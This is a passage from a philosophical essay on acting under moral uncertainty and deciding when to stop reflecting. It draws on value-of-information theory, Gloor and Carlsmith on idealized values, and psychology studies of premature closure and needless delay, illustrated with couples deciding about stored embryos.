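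In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Andrew Sepielli replies that people can be moved by what might matter. If Martha thinks the cow's suffering might count, she can be moved to some degree by the suffering itself. Similarly, someone who drives to a shop that may be closed is motivated by the groceries. Sepielli also doubts that concern for morality as such is bad when limited to cases of uncertainty. Martha can care directly about people and animals when she is confident about what matters, and aim at doing right when she is not. He thinks she would show a worse motive if she instead took what he calls a "leap of faith", acting without any guidance about her uncertainty. Finally, he denies that a bad motive for following a rule shows that the rule is false.

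The couple's case supports Sepielli's first reply. A wife who hesitates to discard her embryos because they might have a claim to life is thinking about the embryos.

Weatherson also points out that moral mistakes differ from factual ones. A woman who takes her spouse to a good restaurant that happens to serve them a bad meal has no reason to feel guilty, but a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education and not his daughter's does, however sincere and common his attitudes are. This seems right, but it does not count against caution. If the father had suspected that he was being unfair, that would have been a good reason to save for both children.

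Sepielli agrees with Weatherson that we cannot rule out an act just because it might be wrong. We also need to know how wrong it might be and what reasons there are for doing it. Matheson's principle covers only serious wrongs, but it applies regardless of how likely they are, so it works best as a quick test when we lose little by being cautious. Often no option is safe. Weatherson notes that a legislator who bans abortion or meat also takes a serious moral risk, by restricting people's liberty possibly without sufficient reason.

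### Choosing what can be undone

Another possible policy is to prefer an act that leaves the other options available. Vlad can wait ten minutes and crush the car then if it turns out to be empty, but he can't undo crushing it. Similarly, a couple who pay to store their embryos can still discard them or donate them to research next year, but neither of those choices can be reversed.

A reversible choice lets the couple limit the damage if it proves to be a mistake, and reconsider later, when they may know more. It also partly avoids the problem of comparing scores. If a year's delay does little harm on each view they take seriously, they do not need to know how a loss on one view compares with a loss on another. Descartes refused to make binding promises for a similar reason.

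Preferring reversible acts and being morally cautious can lead to different choices. Alice can keep her £20 while she thinks about her obligations and give it away later, but she cannot get it back once she has given it away. A preference for reversible acts therefore favours keeping the money. Matheson's principle favours giving it, because Alice knows that giving is permissible and does not know that keeping it is. Matheson's advice looks better here, because a child who catches malaria while Alice delays may not recover. She has to consider how her delay affects other people, as well as whether she can still change her mind.

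Few acts are completely reversible. The couple cannot recover the storage fees or the time, and the wife's chances of carrying another pregnancy fall as she gets older. If they renew the contract often enough, they will in effect have ruled out using the embryos without ever choosing to. A reversible act is therefore most useful for a limited period and with a plan to return to the question.

Sometimes every option is irreversible. Weatherson describes Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. She is fairly sure, but not certain, that it is permissible. She cannot keep both options open for long, since each week of waiting is another week of pregnancy. It is also not obvious which option is morally safer. Sepielli mentions arguments that carrying a pregnancy to term is the morally riskier choice, and Weatherson allows that Agnes may have duties to herself.

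Agnes can first look for an option that is tolerable on every view she takes seriously, as B was in the wife's example. If there is none, she has to rely on her credences and on whatever comparisons of the stakes she can defend. When those comparisons fail, following the most likely view is at least better than delaying until she no longer has a choice. Once she has chosen, she should follow Descartes's advice to the travellers and carry out her decision without reopening it every day.

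She can do this without making up her mind about the moral question. The same is true of a couple who discard their embryos when the storage period ends. If a friend later asks what to do with hers, they can tell her what they chose and that they still do not know whether it was right.

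## Deciding when to stop reflecting

A couple who pay for another year of embryo storage have more time to think, and eventually they will have thought enough. Sextus had no rule for recognising that point, but decision theorists do. They treat inquiry as an action like any other and compare its likely benefits with its drawbacks. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, concludes that people should stop inquiring when they could do something else with a higher expected utility, even something as minor as making a sandwich. Expected utility works like expected choiceworthiness, except that the scores measure how much a person values each outcome.

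The value of information is how much better a person expects to choose if she learns it first. If nothing she could learn would change her choice, the information has no value for that choice.

### Whether to ask for another opinion

Suppose the couple want no more children and must choose between donating their embryos to research and letting them perish, and neither choice can be reversed. They have a credence of 0.6 in a moral view on which donating is right, and 0.4 in a view on which using embryos for research is wrong. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so donating today has an expected value of 60.

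They can consult at most two advisers, who form their opinions independently. Whichever view is correct, each adviser has an 80% chance of recommending the right choice. Each consultation delays the decision, which lowers the score by 5. The table shows what each choice contributes to the expected score, depending on what the first adviser recommends. For example, there is a 0.6 chance that donating is right and a 0.8 chance that the adviser will then recommend it, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48.

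| | Adviser recommends donating | Adviser recommends letting them perish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Let them perish | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Without advice, the couple have to choose one row, and the better row is worth 60. With advice, they can choose the better number in each column, for a total of 48 + 32 = 80. The first adviser's opinion is therefore worth 20 and costs 5.

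If the first adviser recommends donating, the couple's credence that donating is right rises to about 0.86. A second adviser who disagreed would bring it back to 0.6, and they would still donate. A second opinion can't change their choice, so they should stop seeking advice.

If the first adviser recommends letting the embryos perish, their credence in that view rises to about 0.73, and they expect 72.7 from acting on it. A second adviser who disagreed would return them to 0.6 in favour of donating, and they would donate. Averaging over what the second adviser might say, they expect 80 if they ask. The second opinion is therefore worth about 7.3, more than the 5 they would lose by asking, so they should continue.

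The plan is worth 83.2 before costs. They always pay for the first consultation and have a 44% chance of paying for the second, so the costs average 7.2 and the plan is worth 76 after costs. If they booked both advisers at the start, they would get only 73.2, because they would often pay for an opinion that could not change their decision. If each consultation cost more than 7.3, they should never ask a second adviser, and if it cost more than 20, they should act now.

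Several conversations together may change a person's mind even when the next one alone could not. Suppose the couple began with a credence of 0.85 that donating is right, and each consultation reduced the value of the outcome by 4. No single adviser could change their choice, but two who both disagreed with them could. Consulting one adviser, and a second only if the first disagrees, would have an expected value of about 86, compared with 85 for acting at once. Pettigrew compares inquiries like this to a course of dental treatment, which can be worth starting even though some of the appointments make things worse, provided the patient is likely to finish.

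### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in a three-page note in 1967. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Both probabilities may be correct relative to the evidence used, yet everyone would rather bet on the second. Good answered that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she chooses, and expects to do better if some possible result would make her prefer a different option. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had worked out a version that he never published.

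The proof generalises what the couple did with the table. Write v(j, k) for what option j contributes to the expected score when the observation has result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ v(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ v(j, k).

The left side is the total score from choosing the best option for each result, and the right side is the total from choosing a single option for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that wants to maximise total income after tax will do at least as well by giving each American state the tax regime that is best for that state as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

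The theorem is about expectations, so free evidence can still turn out badly. In one of Pettigrew's examples, you think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. You expect 7 from going out, so you would stay in. Then you learn that it is not raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10, so you go. It turns out to be windy and you get 6, though you would have got 8 if you hadn't learned this true fact.

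Good also needed several assumptions. The information has to be free, and Ahmed and Salow count time, lost opportunities and "constant dithering" as costs, as well as money. Information is never free for couples with embryos in storage, though they can subtract its cost, as in the example. The person must value the outcomes in the same way before and after getting the information. She must also trust her later self to learn from the evidence and act on it sensibly. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should decline the experiment, even if it is free.

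Ahmed and Salow argue that free information can be harmful even to someone with no worm in his brain. They imagine a clock with no numbers and a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. A glance tells you the hand's position to within one. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. So a glance makes you favour "even" whenever the number is odd, and "odd" whenever it is even. If someone is about to offer you bets on odd and even, you should not look. The example relies on the disputed claim that you can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. This may be true in moral reflection, since people often cannot say exactly what they learned from a formative experience.

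### Thinking without new evidence

People often reflect on their values without learning any new facts. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to this case, because the result holds however a person's credences change, as long as she now regards the change as learning. Roughly, this means that if she were told a week's thought would leave her 90% confident that donating is right, she should be willing to become 90% confident straight away.

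Pettigrew describes a weaker condition, called Total Trust, that is also sufficient. Suppose a wife learns only that her later self will expect donating to score at least 70. To meet the condition, she should then expect it to score at least 70 too, and the same should hold for any other quantity and threshold. She can probably meet it if she expects to spend a week reading carefully. If she expects a week of pressure from her mother-in-law, she probably can't, and judging by her current views, it would be better to decide before the visit.

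Some people would reject Good's theorem for other reasons. Pettigrew notes that it fails in decision theories that allow for aversion to risk or to unknown probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that, on the plausible theories of how to choose, it also fails for people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, meaning that no single number represents them. Few couples could honestly put a single number on their confidence that embryos matter, so this exception may apply to most people who face the choice.

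### When reflection changes what a person wants

The couple in the example had the fixed goal of making the right choice, and the advisers only changed the couple's credences about which choice that was. But reflection can also change a person's goals. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist intends to give away an inheritance, and knows that she will keep it if she reads the book. By her present values, giving scores 100 and keeping scores 0, so reading the book would make the outcome 100 points worse. By the values she would have afterwards, the scores are reversed, and reading the book would have prevented a serious mistake.

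She cannot use Good's theorem to choose the scores. Asking whether she trusts her later self doesn't help either, because that is what she is trying to decide. She could restore a fixed goal by treating the change as a discovery about what is really worth wanting, but that assumes there is something to discover.

### Uncertain values and under-defined values

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor distinguishes being uncertain about one's idealized values from having under-defined values, though the two can feel the same. Someone is uncertain if there is a fact about what she would value when wise and fully informed, and she does not know it. Her values are under-defined if nothing about her settles what they are. In that case, she might reflect under ideal conditions and remain undecided, or she might reach a confident answer but reach a different one if she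 started again slightly differently.

The couple's 0.6 could describe either condition. It might be their credence that every good way of reflecting would lead them to favour donation. Or it might be the share of good ways of reflecting that would lead them to favour it, with the rest leading them away from it and neither result more truly theirs. In the second case, there is no right answer for an adviser to be 80% reliable about, so she could tell them only where one line of reflection leads.

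Couples who do not know which condition they are in can still make a rough calculation. Suppose that if their values are under-defined, both choices are equally good and advice gains them nothing. The first adviser's opinion was worth 20 when they were sure a right answer existed, so it is worth 10 if they think there is only a 50% chance of one. As long as they put that chance above 25%, the opinion is worth more than the 5 they give up to get it. Doubts about whether a right answer exists should therefore make them stop sooner, but only serious doubts should make them stop before asking anyone.

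### Gloor's two strategies

Gloor describes idealized values in terms of a procedure for reaching them, made up of an environment for reflection and a strategy for using it. In his favourite environment, a person lives somewhere comfortable and has a highly intelligent AI adviser. She can talk to simulated philosophers, and she can run simulated copies of herself to find out what she would think if she had grown up in a poorer family or read different authors first. Her strategy determines what she asks, which experiments she runs and when she stops.

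Someone reflecting on her values with a conservative strategy protects some of her opinions from change, and these become her convictions. With an open-minded strategy, she tries to learn as much as she can without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. Most people fall between the extremes, and someone may be conservative about one question and open-minded about another. A person at the conservative extreme has made up her mind and has no more use for reflection. Even the most open-minded person has to start forming convictions at some point, because the reflection procedure has to produce an answer.

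Gloor doubts two assumptions that would make it easy to say when to stop reflecting. The first is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If it were true, a person should form convictions once she knows enough to see what is correct. The second is that there is a single fact about what she would conclude. He thinks ideas such as "doing good impartially" have several defensible versions, which differ, for example, on whether it is good to create additional happy people. We can discover a lot about the options, but in his view we also have to commit to one or accept that our values may remain under-defined.

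He does not think under-defined values are always a problem. Many gaps in a person's values would never affect what she does. Someone who understands that her reflection may not reach a unique answer can reasonably accept the risk. But a person should worry if she avoids forming convictions because she mistakenly expects the answer to become clear on its own.

### The judgment calls in any procedure

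Gloor argues that a person has to make many judgments just to set up open-minded reflection, even though it may seem the safer choice because it rules nothing out. She has to choose between reflecting alone, where loneliness may distort her thinking, and bringing friends, whose values she may drift toward. She also has to decide whether she would trust a version of herself with enhanced intelligence or new emotions. The absence of urgent problems could affect the result. Many people commit to a cause because they see others suffering, and she might never be moved to do so in a peaceful house with the outside world on pause. The order in which she hears arguments may matter too.

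Each of these judgments already involves something like a conviction. Gloor asks why, if she is competent to make them before she starts, she is not also competent to form convictions about morality itself. He adds that most of us know more about basic moral questions than about designing a series of virtual-reality experiments, so our moral intuitions may be more reliable.

This argument works well against elaborate procedures but less well against ordinary ones. A couple can be quite sure that they should not decide in the week after a miscarriage, and that both of them should be heard, even if they have no idea what they owe their embryos. Judgments about how to reflect are sometimes much easier than judgments about the question itself, and people can rely on them even if they are not justified in holding any moral conviction.

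Gloor also lists ways in which a long reflection could go wrong. Someone might enter a simulation to learn about pleasure and stay there for centuries. She might become so disoriented that she picks a set of values just to be finished. An adviser that tries to be neutral might still steer her by how it words things. She might meet arguments that exploit features of the human mind. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values to get more. They come to believe that they have had a moral insight, but anyone watching would suspect that something had gone wrong.

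These dangers are a reason to protect opinions that one would hate to lose. As Gloor concedes, they are also a reason for humility about one's present opinions, since the mind that might fail during a long reflection also formed those opinions. Fallibility is a reason to doubt both early convictions and the use of reflection to correct them, and it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Carlsmith on creating one's values

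Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by criticising the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of her would value it. On this view, she needs to know which idealized version counts. Knowing every relevant fact would prevent some mistakes, such as caring for a robot because she believes it is a puppy. But she could know all the facts and still not know how far to trust a general principle when it conflicts with her intuition about a case, and a being that knew everything might be too unlike her for its values to show what is valuable for her.

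She could choose the version she now admires most, but her present ideals may conflict or be mistaken. She could instead let her idealized self decide how to idealize her, but that is circular, and almost any process could produce a self who approves of it. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

The process also has no natural end. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years of thought. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, with further copies to check each step. A person who will accept only an answer that more reflection could not improve may never accept one.

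Carlsmith concludes that people cannot go on forever trying to match the selves they would become through ideal reflection. He says they have to "actively create" themselves, and often have to do so now. Their hypothetical selves can advise them, but they decide how much authority to give that advice. If they learned that ideal reflection would turn them into monsters, they could refuse to follow it.

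Even if she creates her values, she still has reason to be careful, because Carlsmith allows for at least two kinds of error. She can choose poor means to something she already values. And her possible idealized selves may all reject some things, such as torturing cats, even if they disagree about much else. He admits that he has no full account of how a choice can create a value without being arbitrary, but people who have made large commitments may still recognise what he describes. A man who decides to adopt a child does not first have to prove that his ideal self would choose fatherhood, and once he has decided, the child's interests give him reasons he did not have before.

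### The realist's reply and the wager

A moral realist can reply that Gloor and Carlsmith have shown only that the right answer is hard to find. If a person reflects twice and reaches different conclusions, at least one conclusion is mistaken. And if she creates a value that permits a seriously wrong act, the act is still wrong. On this view, morality is not under-defined even if her values are, and she should stay open-minded for as long as she reasonably can.

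Gloor answers that any form of realism with practical consequences should lead us to expect philosophically sophisticated people to agree after ideal reflection. He thinks they would not, and observes that people start from very different and very strong intuitions on questions such as whether non-existence is bad for anyone. Some realists would reject this test. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes non-naturalism as the view that normative facts exist "over and above" facts about the natural world, and a non-naturalist can say that everyone might agree and still be wrong. But this makes it harder to know when to stop reflecting. If even agreement among ideal reasoners would not show that they had found the truth, a person needs some independent reason to trust her moral intuitions before more reflection will reassure her.

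Others accept that realism is probably false but act as though it were true. They feel that their choices would matter much less without a moral truth, so they think they have little to lose by betting that there is one. In practice, this usually means continuing to reflect with an open mind. Gloor rejects the non-naturalist version of this wager as question-begging, because it has force only for someone who has already committed to following non-natural moral facts above everything else.

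Gloor takes the naturalist version more seriously. In the naturalist realism he considers, moral truth consists of whatever features of doing good would persuade every sophisticated reasoner. Someone who wants to prevent suffering would care about it just as much if she learned that other reasonable people would never share her view. Gloor compares her to an athlete who discovers that there is no single ideal of fitness, because marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies. She can keep training for the marathon without thinking that the sprinters are mistaken. So a conviction can matter as much to an anti-realist as a moral truth does to a realist, and neither the possibility of realism nor that of anti-realism automatically outweighs the other.

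Suppose a woman has built her career around preventing animal suffering and has a credence of 0.1 in realism. If realism is true, she expects to gain 40 from further open-minded reflection, because it would correct her mistakes. If realism is false, she expects to lose 30, because she might drop a conviction she had no need to give up. Her expected gain from reflecting is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 30 = −23, so she should keep her conviction. Further reflection would be worthwhile only if her credence in realism were above about 0.43. A person with the same credence but no convictions has nothing of this kind to lose, so she expects to gain 4.

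Gloor therefore holds that the wager succeeds for people who have not yet found a moral view of their own. But even they can lose by reflecting, because it takes time. If reflection delays an important decision and the delay causes a loss of 5, a gain of 4 from reflecting does not make up for it.

The larger difficulty is that anyone with a firm conviction can use this reasoning to protect it. A slaveholder could also count the loss of his present outlook as a drawback of reflection. Gloor recognises that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, and he takes this as a reason to expect further surprises. He would let someone rely on an early conviction only if she had a solid grasp of the alternatives. He suggests testing this by whether she can state her opponents' position so well that they would take her for one of their own. Most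 slaveholders could not have done this for the abolitionists, let alone for the people they enslaved. The test excludes people who have protected their opinions by never listening to the other side, though passing it does not guarantee that a conviction is sound.

### When to form a conviction

Gloor thinks no moment for forming convictions is ideal for everyone, because people differ in what they understand and what they already care about. Some people find that they are convinced once they understand a debate. For others, he thinks it is reasonable to wait if they have tried to form a view and are still unsure, or if they suspect that they are missing important options. He thinks it is a mistake to wait for the sense of arbitrariness to disappear if they have never practised forming their own views, since it may never disappear. He also thinks it is a mistake for them to distrust their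 judgment merely because other people have different basic intuitions. This last point depends on his anti-realism, because if there is a moral truth, the disagreement is evidence that someone has missed it.

He also distinguishes good reasons for committing early from bad ones. Fear that a long reflection would weaken your attachment to something you care about deeply can be a good reason. Two bad reasons are believing that you cannot be wrong about your values and believing that a rational person must have a complete set of preferences.

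A commenter on Gloor's essay asked how anyone could safely form a moral conviction while we are still confused about consciousness and other basic questions. Better technology might one day let people think of arguments that nobody can think of now. The commenter saw no way to keep a conviction against a persuasive new argument except by refusing to hear it, which seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that a conviction need not be so rigid. A person with a conviction is very confident that she will keep her opinion, and she guards it against changes she would not endorse, such as giving in to social pressure. She can still change her mind for reasons she respects, but doing so often would show that she had been overconfident.

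Gloor agreed with the commenter about consciousness, which he thought most people could leave open because little depended on settling it soon. He gave a different answer about how much to live for others and how much for oneself. In his view, everyone has to answer that question somehow, and the choice is urgent. A person can already read the main arguments and meet people whose lives are much harder than hers, so she gains little by waiting for a cleverer adviser.

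A couple's decision about their embryos falls somewhere between these two questions. They can arrange this month to hear from another couple who donated theirs, but if they are waiting for a theory of consciousness, they will probably wait longer than any clinic will store the embryos.

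## Signs of stopping too early and of never stopping

A couple deciding what to do with their stored embryos might refuse to choose until someone explains consciousness and think they are just being careful, or choose on the day the storage bill comes and think the answer was obvious. People have trouble noticing either mistake while they are making it, so it helps to know what behavior goes with each. Psychologists have studied both, though mostly with questions about strangers, illnesses and purchases.

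### The wish for a definite answer

Some people settle questions early because they dislike leaving them open. In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster call this the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite knowledge, whatever it turns out to be. Some people feel it more strongly than others, and circumstances can also bring it on. People who feel this need tend to take the first answer available ("seizing") and then keep it for as long as possible ("freezing").

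Early experiments tried to make people stop too soon by hurrying them. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) studied 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on ethnic stereotypes and on what they first learned about a person, and that fear of being judged wrong would make them rely on these less. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three further experiments that confirmed the predictions about first impressions. Tiredness seems to have the same effect as hurry. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, students who had just sat a long university exam gave more weight to early information about a person than other students did. The difference disappeared when they had to answer for their impressions, which suggests that the tired students could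 still take in the later information but did not think it worth the effort.

A wish for closure may not explain all of this. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008) reports that experimental pressures such as noise and short deadlines reduced both people's effort and their performance, whereas a naturally strong need for closure did not reduce both. The researchers concluded that noise and hurry also use up mental capacity. So a woman who signs a consent form in a crowded waiting room may want the matter over with, or she may be unable to think clearly.

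The order effect that many of these experiments measured is also in doubt. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* found no sign that early information counted for more when 1,395 people judged the videotaped behaviour of 200 others. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2018 study that found a small effect. People in a hurry might still show an order effect that relaxed people do not, but its size is uncertain.

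If the need for closure is a desire for any definite answer, it should affect how people judge questions of value as much as how they judge strangers. People may even freeze on an answer more easily when it concerns values, since they may never find out whether they judged correctly.

### Doctors who stop looking

Medicine provides better evidence about early closure, because doctors often learn later what was wrong with the patient. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Faults in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and the most common cause was premature closure, meaning a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Doctors seldom lacked the necessary knowledge.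 But the sample contained only errors, and the reviewers knew that. Doctors presumably also stop early in many cases they get right, so we can't learn from this study how risky stopping early is.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 written cases to 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Some versions of the cases included a striking but misleading detail. For example, one patient was a lawyer with stomach pain who had cirrhosis of the liver. His operation for prostate cancer five years earlier could easily lead a student to conclude that the cancer had returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average accuracy was 0.27 without a misleading detail, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning.

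The researchers also timed the students. Those who met the misleading detail at the start spent 0.44 seconds on each word of the case, compared with 0.49 seconds when there was no such detail. A detail at the end still caused mistakes but did not significantly change reading time. This fits the idea that an early, vivid clue leads people to pay less attention to what follows. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students might instead have been reading on only to confirm their first guess. The researchers had also told the students to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct, which probably made the effect larger.

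We cannot score a couple's accuracy this way, but we can ask how much attention they gave to what they heard second. If the wife first thought about the question when a friend miscarried, and has only skimmed what she has read since, she has some reason to reread it carefully.

### Whether checklists and forced alternatives help

The obvious remedy is to make people consider alternatives. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested this with 90 medical students and six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest did the same using a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses. The checklist included the correct diagnosis for only half of the cases, and the students using it knew that the correct one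 might be missing.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 59 |
| Told to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| Given a list without the right answer | 43% | 68 |
| Given a list with the right answer | 75% | 73 |

Writing down alternatives made little difference. A list helped a great deal if it contained the right answer, but students with an incomplete list were more confident than those with no list and no more accurate. Anyone who hopes to avoid moral mistakes by listing considerations faces the same problem, because nobody can guarantee that such a list is complete. A couple who have worked through one may feel surer of their answer even if the list leaves out what matters most.

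Other research on diagnosis is only slightly more encouraging. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. When three studies that had first trained people with the tool were excluded, the average gain was a fifth of a standard deviation. In *Diagnostic Errors*, neither checklists nor extra time significantly reduced mistakes among postgraduate trainees. Trainees given twice as much time used little of the extra, spending an average of 68 seconds on each case instead of 52. A clinic that gives couples another year may also find that they hardly use it.

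*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes one of the more successful methods, which is also more demanding. Doctors commit to a diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect if it were correct but which are absent. They then do the same for each alternative. The third list is the most useful addition for questions of value, because people rarely look for what is missing. Suppose a husband believes that an embryo has the same claim to life as a child. He might then expect to grieve for embryos that failed to implant during fertility treatment roughly as he would for a child. If he feels no such grief, he needs to explain why, though his belief could still be true.

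### Paying to wait for a result that changes nothing

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the best-known study of needless delay, an experiment by Tversky and Shafir. Students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but they could pay a nonrefundable $5 to extend it by a day. One group of 66 would learn their exam result after the original deadline but before the extended one. Two other groups, each of 67, already knew whether they had passed or failed.

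| | Result unknown | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 32% | 54% | 57% |
| Do not buy it | 7% | 16% | 12% |
| Pay $5 to wait | 61% | 30% | 31% |

More than half of the students bought the holiday when they had passed the exam, and more than half when they had failed. But most of those who did not know the result paid to find out before deciding. Shafir and colleagues think this is because students who pass see the holiday as a reward and those who fail see it as a consolation. Students who do not know their result have no definite reason to go, even if they would go in either case.

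The figures alone do not prove this, because each group contained different students. Perhaps 12% would have gone only if they passed and 16% only if they failed, and these students would have had a good reason to wait. About 30% paid even when they already knew the result. Together these students could account for almost all of the 61%. But this would require everyone who turned down the holiday after one result to want it after the other, which is unlikely. Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* also reports that people choose consistently once they are made aware of their preference in each case. If the students' preferences had depended on the result, thinking about those preferences should have given the students more reason to wait.

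Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the study online with a larger sample of 890 people and found an effect at least as strong as the original. Results were very similar in the part of the study where the same people answered every version. But they did not reproduce a companion finding about gambles, so people may not avoid decisions under uncertainty as generally as the holiday experiment suggests.

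The lesson of this experiment is easier to apply to values than the medical results are, because people don't have to know the right answer. They only have to ask what they would do after each possible result. A couple might find that they would donate their embryos to research whatever a counsellor told them. Wanting to understand what they are giving up would still be a good reason to see the counsellor, but not to postpone the donation, unless they would regret having signed the form first.

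### Torn between two good options

People also put off choosing when they like more than one option. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two attractive ones and went home with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one.

Tversky and Shafir reproduced this with imaginary CD players. When a shop offered a popular Sony player at a bargain price, 34% of students chose to wait and learn more. When it also offered a better Aiwa player at a higher but equally attractive price, 46% chose to wait. When the second player was clearly worse than the Sony, only 24% waited, because the comparison gave them a reason to buy the Sony.

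Waiting could have been sensible here if people took two bargains as a sign that there were more to find. The researchers therefore ran a version with real rewards and nothing to wait for. They paid 80 students $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire, then let them exchange the money for a prize worth more than $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the money, compared with 53% when they could choose either that pen or a pair of plastic ones. The stakes were small, but Shafir and colleagues mention similar effects among experienced doctors making hypothetical medical decisions.

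A couple could do the same with their embryos. They might gladly donate them to research if the only alternative were storage, but keep paying for storage once the clinic also offers to give them to another couple. They should ask whether they would prefer each kind of donation to another year of storage. If they would, and expect to learn nothing more, even tossing a coin would be better than renewing the contract. Being torn between moral options is sometimes informative, though. A shopper who cannot choose between two CD players loses little by picking either, but the couple should give themselves some time, because their hesitation about giving embryos to strangers may be the first sign of an objection they have not yet put into words.

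### Withholding because it is convenient

Some people, unlike the students in these experiments, would prefer not to have an answer. McGrath thinks a politician who suspends judgment on climate change to suit his donors can be blameworthy even if the motive is unconscious, because suspending judgment is a way of controlling what one believes.

McGrath also distinguishes suspending judgment from merely refraining from judgment. Someone who refrains deliberately leaves a judgment unmade, whether or not they intend to make it later. If a friend asks you something that doesn't interest you, you may think for a moment, realise you don't know and drop the subject. The politician may be doing this while telling voters he is waiting for the science. If he were really waiting, we would expect him to read the reports when they come out, or at least ask someone what they found.

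A delay can suit someone and still be justified. A couple who cannot face a decision may also have good reasons to wait for a medical report. It helps to imagine the interests reversed. If the politician would find the same evidence convincing when his donors sold solar panels, the evidence is not why he is delaying.

### What to look for

These experiments suggest some practical signs of mistakes in moral reflection, though the researchers did not design them to detect such mistakes. None of these signs proves that a judgment is wrong or that a delay is unjustified.

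One sign that a person has stopped too early is that she cannot say what would make her reopen the question. Someone who has weighed the alternatives can usually name the consideration that came closest to changing her mind, even if she thinks nothing is likely to change it now. A person who is certain that slavery is wrong may be unable to imagine a good argument for it, but she can still describe the arguments people gave and explain why they fail.

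Another sign of stopping too early is that she cannot state the rival view as its holders would, which is also Gloor's test for whether someone is ready to form a conviction. She should check her version with someone who holds the view. The medical students who wrote their own lists of alternatives often left out the correct diagnosis, and she could just as easily leave out her opponents' best reason.

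Suspending judgment is suspect when the person has set no condition for ending it, or is waiting for information that would not change what she does. She can check whether the information matters by writing down beforehand what she would do after each result. A standard of proof that rises as the evidence comes in is also a bad sign. For example, she might withhold judgment at a credence of 0.7 because she requires 0.8, then require 0.9 once she reaches 0.8. She may have learned that a mistake would be worse than she thought, but if not, she will probably raise the requirement again at 0.9.

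### A committee and a test on mice

Suppose a university committee has to decide whether a laboratory may keep using a test to look for new antidepressants. In the test, researchers put a mouse in a tank of water and time how long it swims before giving up. The committee meets at the end of a long day, and the meeting begins with a film of a struggling mouse. After twenty minutes, seven of the nine members want to end the test.

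Before they vote, the chair asks them to write down what would change their minds and why the researchers want to keep the test. Most leave the first question blank. For the second, they write that the researchers are used to the test and need publications. One of the researchers reads the answers and says none of the answers gives her reason. The test shows within a day whether a drug is worth pursuing, and without it she would have to run longer experiments on many more animals.

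The seven members may still be right, but they have not yet considered the strongest argument against them. The chair postpones the vote and asks them to read the researcher's evidence before watching the film again. They also agree to end the test if a new method using cultured cells can identify at least eight out of ten known antidepressants, and to vote in June whatever happens. The laboratory goes on using mice in the meantime, so the committee has a reason to keep the delay short.

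By June, the new method has identified eight. One member now proposes waiting for a study the committee has commissioned on how long the mice remain distressed. The chair asks what everyone would do after each result. If the distress lasts for days, most would end the test because it is too cruel. If it passes within minutes, most would end the test because it has too little to do with depression to justify frightening the mice. They are like the students who would go to Hawaii either way. The study might still affect their decisions about other experiments, but those can wait for it. Having ordered the study may make it harder to vote without it. Clearer Thinking's *Report #9* describes a successful replication of the finding that people value information more when someone has assigned it to them, even if they have no use for it.

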